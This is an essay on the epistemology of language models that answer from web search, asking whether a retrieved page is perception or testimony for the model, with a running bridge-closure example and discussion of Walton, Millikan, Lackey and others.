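# Web search results as testimony or perception in the formation of machine belief

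## How a search result enters a language model's answer

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its predictions fit an enormous body of text. Because the world keeps changing after training ends, developers often connect a model to a search tool so that it can answer questions about recent events, including those from the same day.

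Philosophers classify beliefs about the world partly by how people form them. Someone who sees rain on the window believes by perception that it is raining. Someone whose sister phones to say so believes it by testimony, which means being told something in speech or writing. A model that answers from a web page it has just read is hard to classify. It used a tool it controls to get information about the world, which seems a little like looking, but the information was mostly sentences other people wrote. Which comparison fits better depends a good deal on the steps between the world and the answer.

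Suppose a resident asks a model whether a bridge in her city is closed today. The model searches, and four items come back:

- a local reporter's account of the barriers she saw across the approach road that morning
- a table from an automatic traffic counter, in which the number of vehicles per hour falls to zero after six o'clock
- a still from a fixed camera above the roadway, with no cars in it
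- a page that another language model wrote from the reporter's account, using nothing else

All four results support the same answer, but they were produced in different ways. The reporter had to see the barriers and believe they were barriers before she could write about them. Regardless of what anyone believed, the counter's figures dropped because cars stopped passing over a sensor, and the still shows an empty road because the road was empty. The machine-written page depends on the barriers only through the reporter, so if she went to the wrong bridge, that page is wrong too.

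### From the question to the answer

Retrieval means fetching text or data from outside a model and placing it in the model's input before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the model decides from the prompt whether to search. News, prices and other changing matters should trigger a search, while settled facts and basic mathematics should not. A bridge closure is a changing matter, so it should trigger one. The model then writes the query. Google documents a similar process for its Gemini models, which may generate several queries for one prompt. The wording of a query affects which sources it finds. A query about closures, for example, would probably find the reporter's account and miss the traffic counter's data.

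A search engine does most of its work before a query arrives. Google divides its engine's work into three stages. First, programs called crawlers download pages. Next, the engine analyzes their text and images and stores the results in an index. When a query arrives, the engine picks matching pages from the index and ranks them by relevance and quality, using hundreds of factors that can include the searcher's location and language. Many pages don't make it through all three stages. During indexing, Google also groups pages with similar content and chooses the most representative one to show. This grouping could matter a lot in the bridge example. If the machine-written page follows the reporter's account closely, the engine may treat the two as versions of one page and show only one of them, not necessarily hers. It may show both if the rewriting is looser, which would make one observation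 look like two.

The engine may return only a snippet for each page. Google composes snippets automatically from whatever part of the page best fits the query (*Control your snippets in search results*), so the same page can yield different snippets for different searches. A model can also read beyond the snippet. According to OpenAI, its models can search the web, open a page, and find something within a page. Its reasoning models can refine their searches as they read. Anthropic estimates that a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison or a question about several things can take ten or more.

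The retrieved text then enters the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a working memory. The window already holds the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the user's question, and the search results join them, labeled as the output of a tool. The model continues to predict the next word, now from text that includes a reporter's description of some barriers.

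The model does not receive everything the search engine finds. OpenAI lets developers choose how much of the results reaches the model, and caps the context window for web search at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In recent versions of Anthropic's search tool, a Claude model can write and run a short program that filters the results first, and text the program removes never enters the model's input.

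After reading the search results, the model answers, searches again, or acts on what it found, for example by rerouting a delivery van. Answers usually include citations, but these are an imperfect guide to what the model read. OpenAI gives developers a complete list of the URLs a model consulted, and notes that this list is often longer than the list of cited URLs.

### What drops out on the way

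A web page is an arrangement of text, tables and pictures, and most search tools pass on only the text. *SCRIBES* (2025), a paper on extracting data from web pages, points out that the usual conversion programs discard or flatten tables and lists. *PIXELRAG* (2026) describes a Wikipedia page about a football match, full of formation diagrams, penalty icons and lineup tables, that a widely used converter reduced to a nearly empty string. In another case, the table survived conversion but ranked 38th for a text query written to match it, while a search over screenshots of the same pages ranked it second. The paper proposes retrieving screenshots instead of text.

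The choice of converter also matters. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) examines how web pages are prepared for training, which involves the same conversion. On tables, a model trained on one converter's output beat models trained on two others' by 8.2 and 10.3 percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about search, but it suggests that conversion could damage the traffic counter's table, for example by dropping the headings that explain its numbers.

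Opening the page in full does not always help. The tool described in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* extracts a page's full text, but it handles only text and PDF files, cuts off pages that exceed a limit the developer sets, and does not support pages that a script assembles in the browser. Many live data displays are assembled that way, and if the counter's page is one of them, its table will be missing. The tool would not return the camera image either. OpenAI offers image results as a separate option, with short captions on request. The bridge example assumes that the picture itself reaches a model able to process pictures. With a text-only tool, the model would get at most a caption, which is already a description of the picture.

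A search result can also easily lose its author and date. Each result from Anthropic's search tool has an address, a title, the content and the time of the site's last update, but no author field. Google's citations for Gemini include an address and a title, which in Google's own sample is only the website's name. The reporter's name therefore reaches the model only if her byline is in the text and survives the conversion. Anthropic's page-opening tool records when it retrieved a page, but it may return a stored copy older than the live page. Neither the retrieval time nor the time of the last update shows when the reporter was at the barriers, and the bridge could have reopened within hours.

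### Retrieved text and stored knowledge

A model can also answer without looking anything up. When asked for the capital of France, it will produce "Paris" from its weights alone. Engineers call this stored knowledge "parametric memory" because the weights are also known as parameters. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial for users, states that whatever a Claude model knows comes either from training or from the current context. Stored knowledge is available in every conversation, but it comes without a record of the pages behind it and stops at the end of training. Retrieved text can be minutes old and has an address attached, but the model can use it only while it is in the context window.

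A search result does not always stay in the context window. The same tutorial puts the capacity of current flagship Claude models at a million tokens, which long research tasks can still fill. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old search results once the input passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. It removes the oldest results first, replacing each with placeholder text, and keeps the three most recent tool uses. The model's queries and answers stay by default. The window might then show that the model searched for the bridge and said it was closed, but all four items would be gone.

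A model can preserve some of what it found by writing a summary that replaces the whole conversation, though this may lose details, or by saving notes to a file and reading them in a later session. Either way, the model keeps only a sentence it wrote, which may be just "the bridge is closed", with or without any mention of who saw what. If the summary and notes are also lost, the model retains nothing from the search, because reading a page does not change its weights.

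Moving retrieved information into the weights takes further training. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) uses a model with the retrieved evidence in its context as a teacher. Training then adjusts a separate memory component until the same model, without the evidence, makes predictions close to the teacher's. The aim is to avoid repeating the search.

The distinction between the two kinds of memory goes back to early work on retrieval. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each and trained a retriever to match questions with passages. A small language model then read the question joined to a passage. To score a possible answer, the system took the few best-matching passages, multiplied how well each matched the question by how probable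 the answer was given that passage, and added the results. Replacing the Wikipedia copy with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining. Today's models instead write their own queries and read many results together.

One observation from that work has held up better, which is that an answer given after a search may not come from the search. On one standard set of questions, the system answered correctly in 11.8 percent of the cases where none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. In another test, it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. A retrieved passage influenced the start of a book title, but after the first word no passage mattered much more than another. Given only "The Sun", the language model could finish the title from its weights. So if a model reads four items about a bridge and says "closed", the answer may come from any of them, or from something it learned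 in training about bridges in January.

### Belief, perception and testimony

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects as too quick the argument that models have beliefs because they seem to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. People learn about the world from a dictionary, but it is doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Similarly, a context window containing the reporter's account carries information about the bridge, as a printout of the account would. For the model to believe that the bridge is closed, some state of the model must represent it as closed.

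Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that language models have states that represent the world, but they argue that a state must also be subject to a standard of truth to be a belief. A person who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't one, but if she believes it, her belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen. A state that happens to be accurate is therefore not a belief unless it is also supposed to be accurate.

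This is a problem for a model that has only learned to predict text. Its internal states are supposed to help with prediction, and a false picture of the world would serve that purpose if it improved prediction. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs. They think a model might well have beliefs if it is trained further with feedback from people who reward truthful answers, trained on text selected for its truth, or connected to a camera. But they acknowledge that feedback and cameras may not tie a model to truth as tightly as the argument needs, because people reward what they believe to be true and a camera shows how things appear. Still, the models that people use with search tools have generally been trained with human feedback of this kind, so on this account they are at least candidates for belief before they search for anything.

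Hofweber and colleagues do not discuss retrieval, so they do not address whether a language model forms a new belief when it reads a page. They say that humans get evidence by observing the world or by learning from others in communication, and that it is hard to make sense of evidence for a language model, which by itself does neither. A retrieved page is an obvious candidate for such evidence. As a working definition, a belief is a state that represents a claim as true and is defective if the claim is false.

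A perceptual belief is a belief caused by its object through the senses or a device that works like them. When a man on the riverbank sees the barriers and believes that the bridge is closed, the barriers cause his belief through light and his eyes, without relying on anyone else's opinion. If the road had been clear, he would ordinarily have seen a clear road. The definition mentions devices to include cases like a security guard watching a live video feed. It is much less clear whether it also includes the camera still or the counter's table.

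A testimonial belief is a belief held because someone said or wrote that it is so. A woman across town reads the reporter's account and believes that the bridge is closed. The barriers also helped cause her belief, but they did so through what the reporter believed she saw, and the woman relies on the reporter's honesty and care. The definition requires someone who made the claim, and nobody wrote in the counter's table that the bridge is closed. Whether the language model behind the fourth item counts as someone depends on which theory of testimony one accepts.

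Both definitions presuppose a belief, but it is unclear whether a model has beliefs. This report therefore uses the term "retrieval-based state" for the state a model is in when a retrieved document causes it to answer and act as if something were true. The model is in this state when the reporter's account leads it to tell the resident that the bridge is closed and plan her a route around it. The term leaves open whether the state is a belief and, if so, whether the belief is the model's own.

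The word "because" matters in that definition, since the answer might have come from stored knowledge. A measure from Hofweber and colleagues suggests a way to check. They propose to read the strength of a model's belief off the probabilities it gives to possible replies to a question of the form "Is it the case that the bridge is closed?" Add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, do the same for all the ways of saying no, and take

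strength = yes / (yes + no).

Hofweber and colleagues' measure leaves evasive replies out of the sum. They did not design it for retrieved text, but an experimenter could ask the model the same question with and without the reporter's account in its context window. If the figure rises from 0.3 without the account to 0.95 with it, the account made the difference. The figure would show how ready the model is to assent, which a skeptic can accept without conceding that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues call it a measure of belief strength only on the assumption that the model has beliefs, and they exclude models that have learned to lie.

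## Whether a reader can perceive the world through a document

A guard who watches a closed bridge on live video seems to see it, while someone who reads about the closure in a newspaper seems only to have been told about it. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about which devices let people perceive things, mostly using photographs as the test case. Many of their arguments also apply to web pages with little change.

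### Photographs, drawings and beliefs

The debate began with Kendall Walton's *Transparent Pictures* (1984). Walton, a philosopher of art, claims that photographs are transparent, meaning that people literally see things through them. On this view, a woman who looks at an old photograph of her grandfather sees her grandfather. Walton does not mean that she has the impression of meeting him in person, or that the photograph is a good substitute for him. He classes photographs with mirrors and telescopes. A mirror lets people see around corners, and in his view a photograph lets them see things long gone.

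Walton does not extend this to paintings and drawings, even accurate ones. If the grandfather had been smiling, both the photograph and a faithful portrait would have shown a smile, but the portrait would have shown it only because the painter noticed it. A painter who wrongly thought he was frowning would have painted a frown, while the camera would have recorded the smile whatever the photographer thought. The portrait's dependence on the man's face is belief-mediated, meaning that it runs only through the painter's beliefs.

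Cavedon-Taylor (2021), in *Arrangement and Timing*, shows why it can matter whether an image depends on its maker's beliefs. When Leland Stanford wanted to know whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground, he went to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge rather than a sketch artist. A sketch would have shown what the artist believed about the hooves, so using it to test whether such beliefs were true would have been circular. Cavedon-Taylor also notes that photographs often contain things their makers never noticed, such as a stranger pulling a face in the background. This doesn't happen with paintings, at least not in the same way.

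### A test for belief-mediated dependence

A short formula carries Walton's contrast over to texts. Let p be a fact, B the author's belief that p, and T the text she produces. Her belief screens off the fact from the text if

P(T | B, p) = P(T | B).

The left side is the probability that she writes the text given that she believes p and p is true. The right side is the probability that she writes it given only that she believes p. If the two are equal, then once we know she believes p, learning whether p is true doesn't change the probability that she writes the text.

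Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reporter at the bridge believes it is closed on 98 percent of closed mornings and 2 percent of open ones. She publishes a closure report 95 percent of the time when she believes the bridge is closed and 1 percent of the time when she doesn't. Her report is then about 32 times as likely on a closed morning as on an open one (0.931 against 0.029), which makes it good evidence. But among the mornings when she believes the bridge is closed, the chance of a report is 95 percent whether or not she is right, so the bridge's state affects the text only through her belief.

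The camera still behaves differently. Suppose its operator believes that the road is empty, and such beliefs of his are right nine times in ten. The camera produces a picture of an empty road 99 percent of the time when the road is empty and 1 percent of the time when it isn't. Given only the operator's belief, the probability of an empty picture is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. Given also that the road is empty, the probability rises to 0.99, so his belief does not screen off the fact from the picture. The same is true of the traffic counter's table, even though engineers relied on many beliefs when they designed the counter.

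The reporter's belief also screens off the fact from the page that another language model wrote from her account, because the page depends on the fact only through her. Someone who looked only for the beliefs of the page's immediate author might miss this and class the page with the camera still, since that author may have no beliefs at all. For the test to work, B has to include the beliefs of everyone on the route from the fact to the text, including editors and people the reporter interviewed.

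Many real pages are mixtures. A news story may include a chart that updates automatically from the counter, in which case the test gives one answer for the chart and another for the text around it. Independence from the reporter's beliefs also has a drawback. The still and the table record only an absence of cars, and a road can be empty at four in the morning because most people are asleep. A reader has to infer from them that the bridge is closed, whereas the two items that depend on the reporter's belief state it directly.

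### Machines that write descriptions

Independence from belief is not enough for transparency. In 1984, Walton imagined a machine that responds to the light from a scene, as a camera does, but prints an accurate description in words. The printout does not depend on anyone's beliefs about the scene, yet someone who reads it does not see the scene. Image-captioning programs now do much the same job, so a model that receives a machine-written caption instead of the photograph is reading a printout of this kind.

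Walton therefore adds the condition that the process must preserve real similarities between things. People looking at the world or at a photograph tend to confuse things that are alike, such as a house and a barn. People reading a description instead confuse words that look alike, even when the things they name have little in common. Someone skimming a headline might take "bride" for "bridge".

By Walton's standard, nobody sees the traffic through the traffic table, even though the table is produced as mechanically as a photograph. A hurried reader can easily mistake 300 vehicles an hour for 800, because the numerals look similar, but someone standing beside the road would not confuse those two levels of traffic. She might well confuse 300 with 310, which are easy to tell apart in print.

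The condition may not explain everything. Suppose the city published the same counts as a bar chart. The bars for 300 and 310 would look nearly the same and the bar for 800 would be much taller, so the chart would preserve the similarity that the numerals lose. It would still be odd to say that a reader of the chart sees the cars. Edwin Martin raised a similar objection, which Walton describes and then answers in *Looking Again through Photographs*. Earthquakes cause seismograph traces and feet cause footprints just as mechanically as objects cause photographs, but people do not seem to see earthquakes through the traces or feet through the footprints.

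In his 1984 essay, Walton allowed that anyone who dislikes the word "see" could speak of being "in contact with" things. He held that footprints and fossils, like photographs, put people in contact with their causes. The bar chart might do so too. The table of numerals doesn't fit comfortably in either category, and it may be better to treat it as a reading from an instrument.

Walton's condition concerns the mistakes a reader is prone to make, and a language model's mistakes may differ from a person's. A model receives text as tokens rather than shapes, so it should not confuse a 3 with an 8 because they look alike. It might instead confuse words with similar meanings, mixing up "barrier" and "barricade" more readily than "bride" and "bridge". If that were generally so, text would preserve more real similarities between things for a model than for a person. This would somewhat support comparing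 a model's reading to perception, but the idea is speculative, and it would not help with a number like 800, whose tokens need not be related in any orderly way to the quantity.

### Where the viewer stands

Many philosophers think Walton's claim is true for mirrors but false for photographs, and they have looked for the difference. Gregory Currie and Noël Carroll proposed that a person sees an object only if she knows roughly where it is in relation to her. Walton replied with the example of a carnation reflected to a viewer by many mirrors set at unknown angles. She has no idea where the flower is, yet she seems to see it.

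Cohen and Meskin, in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, keep the idea about location but drop the requirement of knowledge. They point out that a person looking at a carnation would still see it if a sudden attack of skepticism destroyed her belief that it was there. Their condition applies to the process that produces the experience. A person x sees an object y through a visual process z only if z carries egocentric information about y, information about where y is in relation to x.

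They use "information" to mean an objective link between probabilities, one that doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in because the room is much more likely to be at 72°F when the thermometer reads 72°F than when it doesn't, and because the reading would have been different if the temperature had been different. It carries no information about another room that is also at 72°F.

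A mirror meets the condition, since moving the carnation would change the view in the mirror. A photograph does not, because its owner can carry it around the world without changing the picture. Live video fails too. Even if a monitor always stays in one place, its picture would have been the same if someone had moved it twenty feet. So on this account even the guard with the video feed doesn't see the bridge. Cohen and Meskin call photographs "spatially agnostic informants", because they carry information about how things look but not about where they are in relation to the viewer. They regard this as a strength, since a photograph is useful in places where no mirror could be.

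All four bridge items fail this test. It is hard to say what passing would involve for a language model. The model runs on computers that may be in another country, and moving them would not change the reporter's account. The closest thing in ordinary search is a result that gives the distance from the user, such as "two miles away". That text would change if the user moved, so it carries egocentric information for her but not for the model. Cohen and Meskin treat their condition as necessary but not sufficient, so even the user does not see the bridge by reading that it is two miles away.

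Yetter-Chappell (2017), in *Seeing through eyes, mirrors, shadows and pictures*, thinks the condition is mistaken. She begins with a clear case of seeing and changes one thing at a time. If a person's eye contained a second retina, and light bounced from the first to the second before her brain processed it, she would still see. Yetter-Chappell then moves one of the reflections three feet in front of the person, so that it happens in a mirror. Next she replaces the mirror with a phone app that shows what its camera picks up, and makes the phone old and slow, so that the image lags. Further steps lead to a film of Kennedy shaking hands with Khrushchev, and then to a single frame from it. She argues that we can see through a still image, because someone who glimpses the murderer in her living room during a flash of lightning has certainly seen him. Yetter-Chappell finds no step at which seeing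 turns into something else.

She argues against the egocentric requirement by imagining a woman with prosthetic eyes, worn on the head, that send signals to her brain by radio. One night, while the woman has them off, a friend steals them as a joke and leaves them on his kitchen table. She wakes up to a view of a kitchen. She does not know where it is, and moving her body would not change what she sees, but she is not blind. One could reply that she still sees where things are in relation to her eyes, but a photograph also shows where things were in relation to the camera. A photograph does involve two detectors of light, the camera and the viewer's eye, but the prosthetic eye could too, if it had a detachable second retina that pranksters could put somewhere else again.

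Moon (2018), in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, argues against the requirement on the grounds that mirrors don't meet it. When a mirror moves away from an object, the image recedes at twice the mirror's speed. A viewer who follows the image at the same speed keeps exactly the same view while her distance from the object changes. If people usually know where a reflected object is, that is because they know the mirror's position and angle, and someone who knew as much about a camera could locate the object in a photograph.

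Moon proposes that normal seeing must happen in real time. If all of a person's vision ran one minute late, a car could knock her down before she had any visual experience of it, and it would be fair to call her blind. Moon adds a second condition, that nothing real be present where the image appears to be. Yetter-Chappell treats delay as a matter of degree, and starlight supports her view, since people say they see stars that may no longer exist. Moon replies that what people ordinarily see is the star's present twinkling and apparent brightness.

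If Yetter-Chappell and Moon are right, a model does not need to know where the bridge is relative to its own hardware to perceive it. But most of what a search returns still fails Moon's condition, because the reporter wrote hours ago and a tool that opens her page may fetch a stored copy. A still from a few seconds ago comes close to meeting the condition, and a model connected directly to the camera would come closer.

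### Belief as part of the mechanism

Yetter-Chappell also rejects Walton's claim that beliefs get in the way of seeing. Her main example is Harold, who has a perfect visual memory and cannot imagine things as other than they were. He paints pictures that nobody can tell from photographs. Every stroke depends on a belief. For example, he picks a shade of blue because he believes it matches the ocean. His painting of Barack and Michelle Obama on election night and a photograph of the same moment would both have been different if the scene had been different. She argues that it is hard to see why it should matter to the viewer that the painting depends on the scene through Harold's beliefs.

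Walton's contrast was that a change in the scene would alter the photograph even if it did not alter the photographer's beliefs. In reply, Yetter-Chappell imagines that before cameras were invented, journalists had dragged Harold around and ordered him to paint. A change in the scene would have altered his painting even if it did not alter the journalists' beliefs. Harold should therefore be compared to the camera, and the journalists to the photographer.

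If Harold's beliefs are always right, the screening-off formula cannot distinguish him from a camera whose operator is never wrong. In both cases, p is true whenever it is believed, so adding p to the condition changes nothing and the two sides of the formula are equal. The formula can distinguish them only when a belief is false, for instance if Harold hallucinates a unicorn and paints it. Yetter-Chappell grants that Harold could malfunction in this way, and adds that cameras malfunction too.

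At that point, whether the fault lies in a belief or in a circuit seems to make little difference to seeing. It would have mattered a great deal to Stanford, because he was worried about a false belief about horses. Belief-mediated dependence may matter more to what a record can prove than to what someone can see through it.

Two more of Yetter-Chappell's cases are closer to an ordinary report. In the first, Anne is like Harold except that she can only draw stick figures. Her drawing leaves out nearly everything, but so does a view of a deer in fog, and people still see the deer. In the second, a doctor watches a monkey move about a room and stimulates a blind patient's brain to give the patient the same visual experiences as the doctor. The doctor's beliefs about the monkey guide every stimulation. Yetter-Chappell concludes that the patient sees the monkey, with the doctor as part of a large,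 scattered prosthetic eye.

One objection to treating the reporter as part of such an eye for the model is that, unlike Harold, she can lie, guess and embellish. Yetter-Chappell does not think this rules out seeing in the good cases, any more than hallucinations rule out ordinary sight. The greater difficulty is that the reporter gives her account in writing. If Harold wrote exact descriptions, he would be Walton's printing machine with beliefs added, and the reason for denying that people see through the printouts had nothing to do with belief. Yetter-Chappell also says that seeing requires a viewer to process the information so that she seems to be confronted with the object itself, and that people may often fail to do this even with photographs. Readers of a news story hardly ever do it, and nobody knows whether a language model has experiences in which anything seems to confront it.

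*Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* takes a stricter view, on which seeing a material object has a distinctive felt character that seeing a face in a mirror or a person in a picture lacks. The series would then end at the first mirror. If this view is correct, no search result could provide perception of a bridge, and a system without experiences could not see one even through its own camera.

### Contact through pictures and through text

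In *On Pictorially Mediated Mind-Object Relations*, Pepp takes up Walton's alternative of speaking about contact, which avoids long arguments over the word "see". She compares seeing a tree through a window, in a photograph, and in a watercolor painted from life. In each case, a causal process carries information from a particular tree to the viewer and brings that tree to mind. According to Pepp, contact consists in an object coming to mind in this way, even if the process passes through a painter's beliefs. Many paintings give viewers no strong feeling of contact, but a person can be in contact with something without feeling that she is.

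There may still be two kinds of contact, one through perception and one through thought. Pepp considers several ways to separate them, and the most promising here is whether the contact depends on a stimulus. A person stops perceiving a tree when she closes her eyes, but she can go on thinking about it. A viewer's link to the tree in the photograph also stops when she closes her eyes, so by this standard the photograph and the watercolor give the same kind of contact as the window. Pepp tentatively concludes that the three links do not differ in any important way.

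She suggests that the approach might extend to language but does not develop the idea. A retrieval-based state does depend on a stimulus. If the reporter's account is deleted from the context window, the model loses its reason to answer that the bridge is closed, unless it has repeated or noted what it read. A human reader can put down the newspaper and still believe that the bridge is closed. This makes the model look more like a perceiver than the human reader does, but only because it does not retain what it read. Forgetting does not turn reading into perception, even for a person with severe amnesia who forgets each page after reading it.

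Pepp's account of contact raises a different difficulty for text. She denies that people are in contact with something they can think of only as whatever fits a certain description. For example, someone who reflects that one living person must be the oldest is not in contact with that person. By contrast, small children and dogs can see a particular tree in a photograph without having a description such as "the tree that reflected light into this camera". If the reporter writes that a cyclist was arguing with a police officer at the barrier, the reader seems able to think of the cyclist only as whoever was doing that, whereas the camera would have presented the cyclist himself. Names might do better than descriptions, since a name need not describe anything.

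### Rain heard through words

Ruth Millikan, a philosopher of language and mind, argues in *Direct Perception Through Language* that understanding language is another form of sensory perception of the world. On her view, someone who hears and understands "It's raining" perceives the rain.

Millikan's argument starts from natural signs. If one thing is a sign of a second, and the second is a sign of a third, then the first is a sign of the third. In her house, a certain sound means that the dehumidifier has come on, which means that a local power failure is over. A child might hear the sound simply as the power coming back, without knowing that there is a dehumidifier. The child doesn't need to infer this from a belief about the dehumidifier. In the same way, patterns on a rabbit's retina are signs of a fox, and the rabbit recognizes the fox without representing the patterns.

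Millikan describes this process as translation. The perceiver turns a sign into an inner representation of what it signifies, without inference. In conversation, the speaker translates her belief into a sentence, and the hearer translates the sentence into a belief of his own. He does not normally infer that it is raining from the premises that she said so and is honest. The speaker's belief is another link in a chain of signs, like the dehumidifier. Millikan treats the sentence "It's raining!" as another sound of rain, alongside the sounds rain makes on a roof, on earth and on snow.

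The traffic table fits this picture. A row of zeros is a sign that no cars passed, which on a busy bridge is a sign that the bridge is closed. Someone who checks the table every day might come to read the zeros directly as "closed". The qualification "on a busy bridge" matters to Millikan's theory. In her summer cabin, an indistinguishable sound comes from the refrigerator and means that there is still propane in the tank, so a listener has to be sensitive to which domain of signs she is in. A reader of the table does too, because zeros mean little if they come from a country lane at night and even less if they come from a broken sensor.

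A language model probably translates in some cases and infers in others. Given the reporter's account and a simple question, a model may answer directly, "The bridge is closed". Models trained to reason in writing may sometimes first note that a local paper reports a closure, that the report is from this morning, and that a second source agrees, and then conclude that the bridge is closed. That looks like inference from premises about a text. If it is, then on Millikan's account the same model could perceive the closure in one answer and infer it in the next.

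### Objections to perception through language

The philosopher Pierre Jacob has raised several objections to Millikan's view. They concern people listening to other people, but each has a counterpart for a model reading a page.

One objection to Millikan is that much language, such as "Close the door," does not report a fact that anyone could perceive. Jacob asks whether Millikan would say that understanding a request consists in intending to comply with it. That theory would be alarming for a model with a search tool, because web pages are full of instructions, some written to manipulate AI systems, and the model ought to be able to understand "ignore the detour signs" without intending to ignore them. A defender of Millikan can avoid the problem by limiting her claim to descriptive sentences. Doing so loses little here, because the definition of a retrieval-based state already concerns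 answering and acting as if something were so.

Jacob also points out that people can tell each other things that nobody could perceive, such as that there is no greatest integer or that democracy is the worst form of government except for the others. The reporter's page may likewise say that the bridge will reopen on Friday. The reopening has not happened yet, so it cannot have caused the reporter's words. A defender of Millikan could again limit the claim, this time to things that a person could have perceived. But this limit is harder to defend than the one about commands, because the model seems to read "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge will reopen on Friday" in the same way. If reading the second isn't perception, the defender has to explain why reading the first is. The best answer is that the difference lies outside the reader, in whether a chain of signs leads back to the fact.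 That position is consistent, but it means that a reader could not tell from the reading alone whether she was perceiving.

Another objection is to Millikan's claim that a hearer need not think about the speaker's mind. Jacob replies that she often must, in order to work out what the speaker means. A speaker in Paris who says on the phone that it is raining may mean that it is raining in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" presumably concerns one household, and "John's book" could be the book John wrote, bought or lost.

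A model faces this problem whenever it reads "the bridge is closed today" and has to determine which bridge and which day. A defender has a good reply for much of the web. A newspaper's name, the city in the headline and the date at the top of the page can settle both questions, just as being in the cabin settles what the humming sound means. Using these cues requires sensitivity to context but no theory of the reporter's mind. People who write for strangers also tend to spell out what friends on the phone leave unsaid. The reply works less well for a joke on a forum, or for a complaint that "they've killed the bridge again", where a reader needs some idea of what the writer intended. And when the search tool has dropped the date, the model may be unable to determine the day, whether or not it thinks about the reporter.

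Jacob's most serious objection is that testimony lacks the detail perception provides. Someone who sees a cup on a table in good light also sees its shape, size, color, orientation and position relative to her. Someone in the next room who hears "There is a cup on the table" may have no definite expectation about any of these. The sentence can't guide a hand to the cup as perception can, because it doesn't include the cup's position relative to the listener.

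Millikan anticipated this. Osorio-Kupferblum's *Hearing it rain* quotes her reply that there is "only a lessening of content in what is perceived", and no loss of directness. Yetter-Chappell's cases support her. The deer in the fog and Anne's stick figures suggest that perception can survive with very little detail, and the stolen eyes suggest that it can survive without egocentric information. A model can also act on the reporter's account without egocentric information. It can reroute a delivery van by changing the route on a map, which works the same way wherever the model is.

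But Osorio-Kupferblum argues that more than content is lost. When a person hears a dog bark, she can attend to how hoarse or agitated it sounds, or where it is coming from, and she may notice these things before she forms any belief about them. If she hears someone say "A dog is barking", she can attend to the message or to the words and their sounds, but attending to the words won't reveal whether the dog is hoarse. Osorio-Kupferblum adds that hearing the real bark gives her something new to remember about dogs, while hearing the sentence only draws on what she already remembers.

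This objection is harder for a defender of Millikan to answer, and it applies fully to the model. Fog hides the deer's antlers, but a person in the fog can walk closer or wait for it to clear. If a still image from the camera is in its context window, a model that can process images could be asked a new question, such as whether the barriers have a gap wide enough for a bicycle, and might find an answer that nobody had thought to write down. If the model has only the reporter's account, rereading it would reveal nothing about the gap unless she mentioned it or something that implies it. Otherwise, the model can only search again for a picture or an account from someone else who looked.

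## Whether a web page testifies to the model that reads it

Reading a reporter's account of a bridge may not count as seeing the bridge, but the reader can still take the reporter's word that it is closed. People ordinarily learn from newspapers this way, and it seems natural to describe a model that answers from a web page in the same terms. However, philosophers disagree about what testimony is, and most of their definitions assume that both the speaker and the hearer are people. The model is not a person, and sometimes the writer of the page isn't either.

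### Rival definitions

On the simplest view, testifying is just asserting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes wide agreement that a testifier must assert something, but much dispute about whether that is enough.

C. A. J. Coady sets three conditions for a statement to count as testimony. The statement must be evidence for what the speaker states, and she must offer it as evidence. She must have the competence, authority or credentials to state the matter truly. And her statement must bear on an unresolved question and be directed to people who need evidence about it. The reporter at the barriers meets all three. If she went to the wrong bridge, though, she arguably lacked the competence to say whether this one was closed, and her article would not be testimony even if its wording were the same. Critics find such results odd.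 If someone with a terrible record on the subject announces that people often burst into flames, she does seem to have testified, although her word is no evidence.

Peter Graham avoids the problem by defining testimony in terms of what the speaker intends and believes. She must offer her statement as evidence, intend her audience to believe that she is competent, and believe that the statement bears on an open question and that her audience needs evidence about it. On this definition, the reporter testifies even if she is reporting from the wrong bridge. Elizabeth Fricker is more permissive still. She places no limits on the subject matter or on how the speaker came by her claim, so someone who guessed that the bridge was closed and wrote it down would also have testified.

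All three definitions require someone who states something, and nobody stated anything in the traffic counter's table or the camera still. The page that another language model wrote contains a statement, but if that model has no intentions, it cannot offer the statement as evidence, as Coady and Graham require. On Fricker's view, whether the page is testimony depends on whether producing the sentence amounts to stating it.

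On Jennifer Lackey's account, an act of communication can be testimony in either of two ways. It is speaker testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information, at least partly through its communicable content. It is hearer testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey that information, again partly through its content. The condition about content rules out cases such as a reporter who reads her story on the radio in a hoarse voice. Listeners may learn that she has a cold, but she has not testified that she has one.

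This distinction helps with documents that their writers never meant anyone to read. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, recalls Lackey's example of Sylvia Plath's diaries, published after her death. Plath did not intend to tell the public anything, but the public can still learn from what she wrote. Similarly, a model can learn from a web page whose author never imagined a machine reader.

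| Item | Coady | Fricker | Graham | Lackey: speaker testimony | Lackey: hearer testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's account | Yes, if she was at the right bridge | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic table | No | No | No | Perhaps, about the counts | Perhaps, about the counts |
| Camera still | No | No | No | Only if someone posts it to make a point | Only in a suitable setting |
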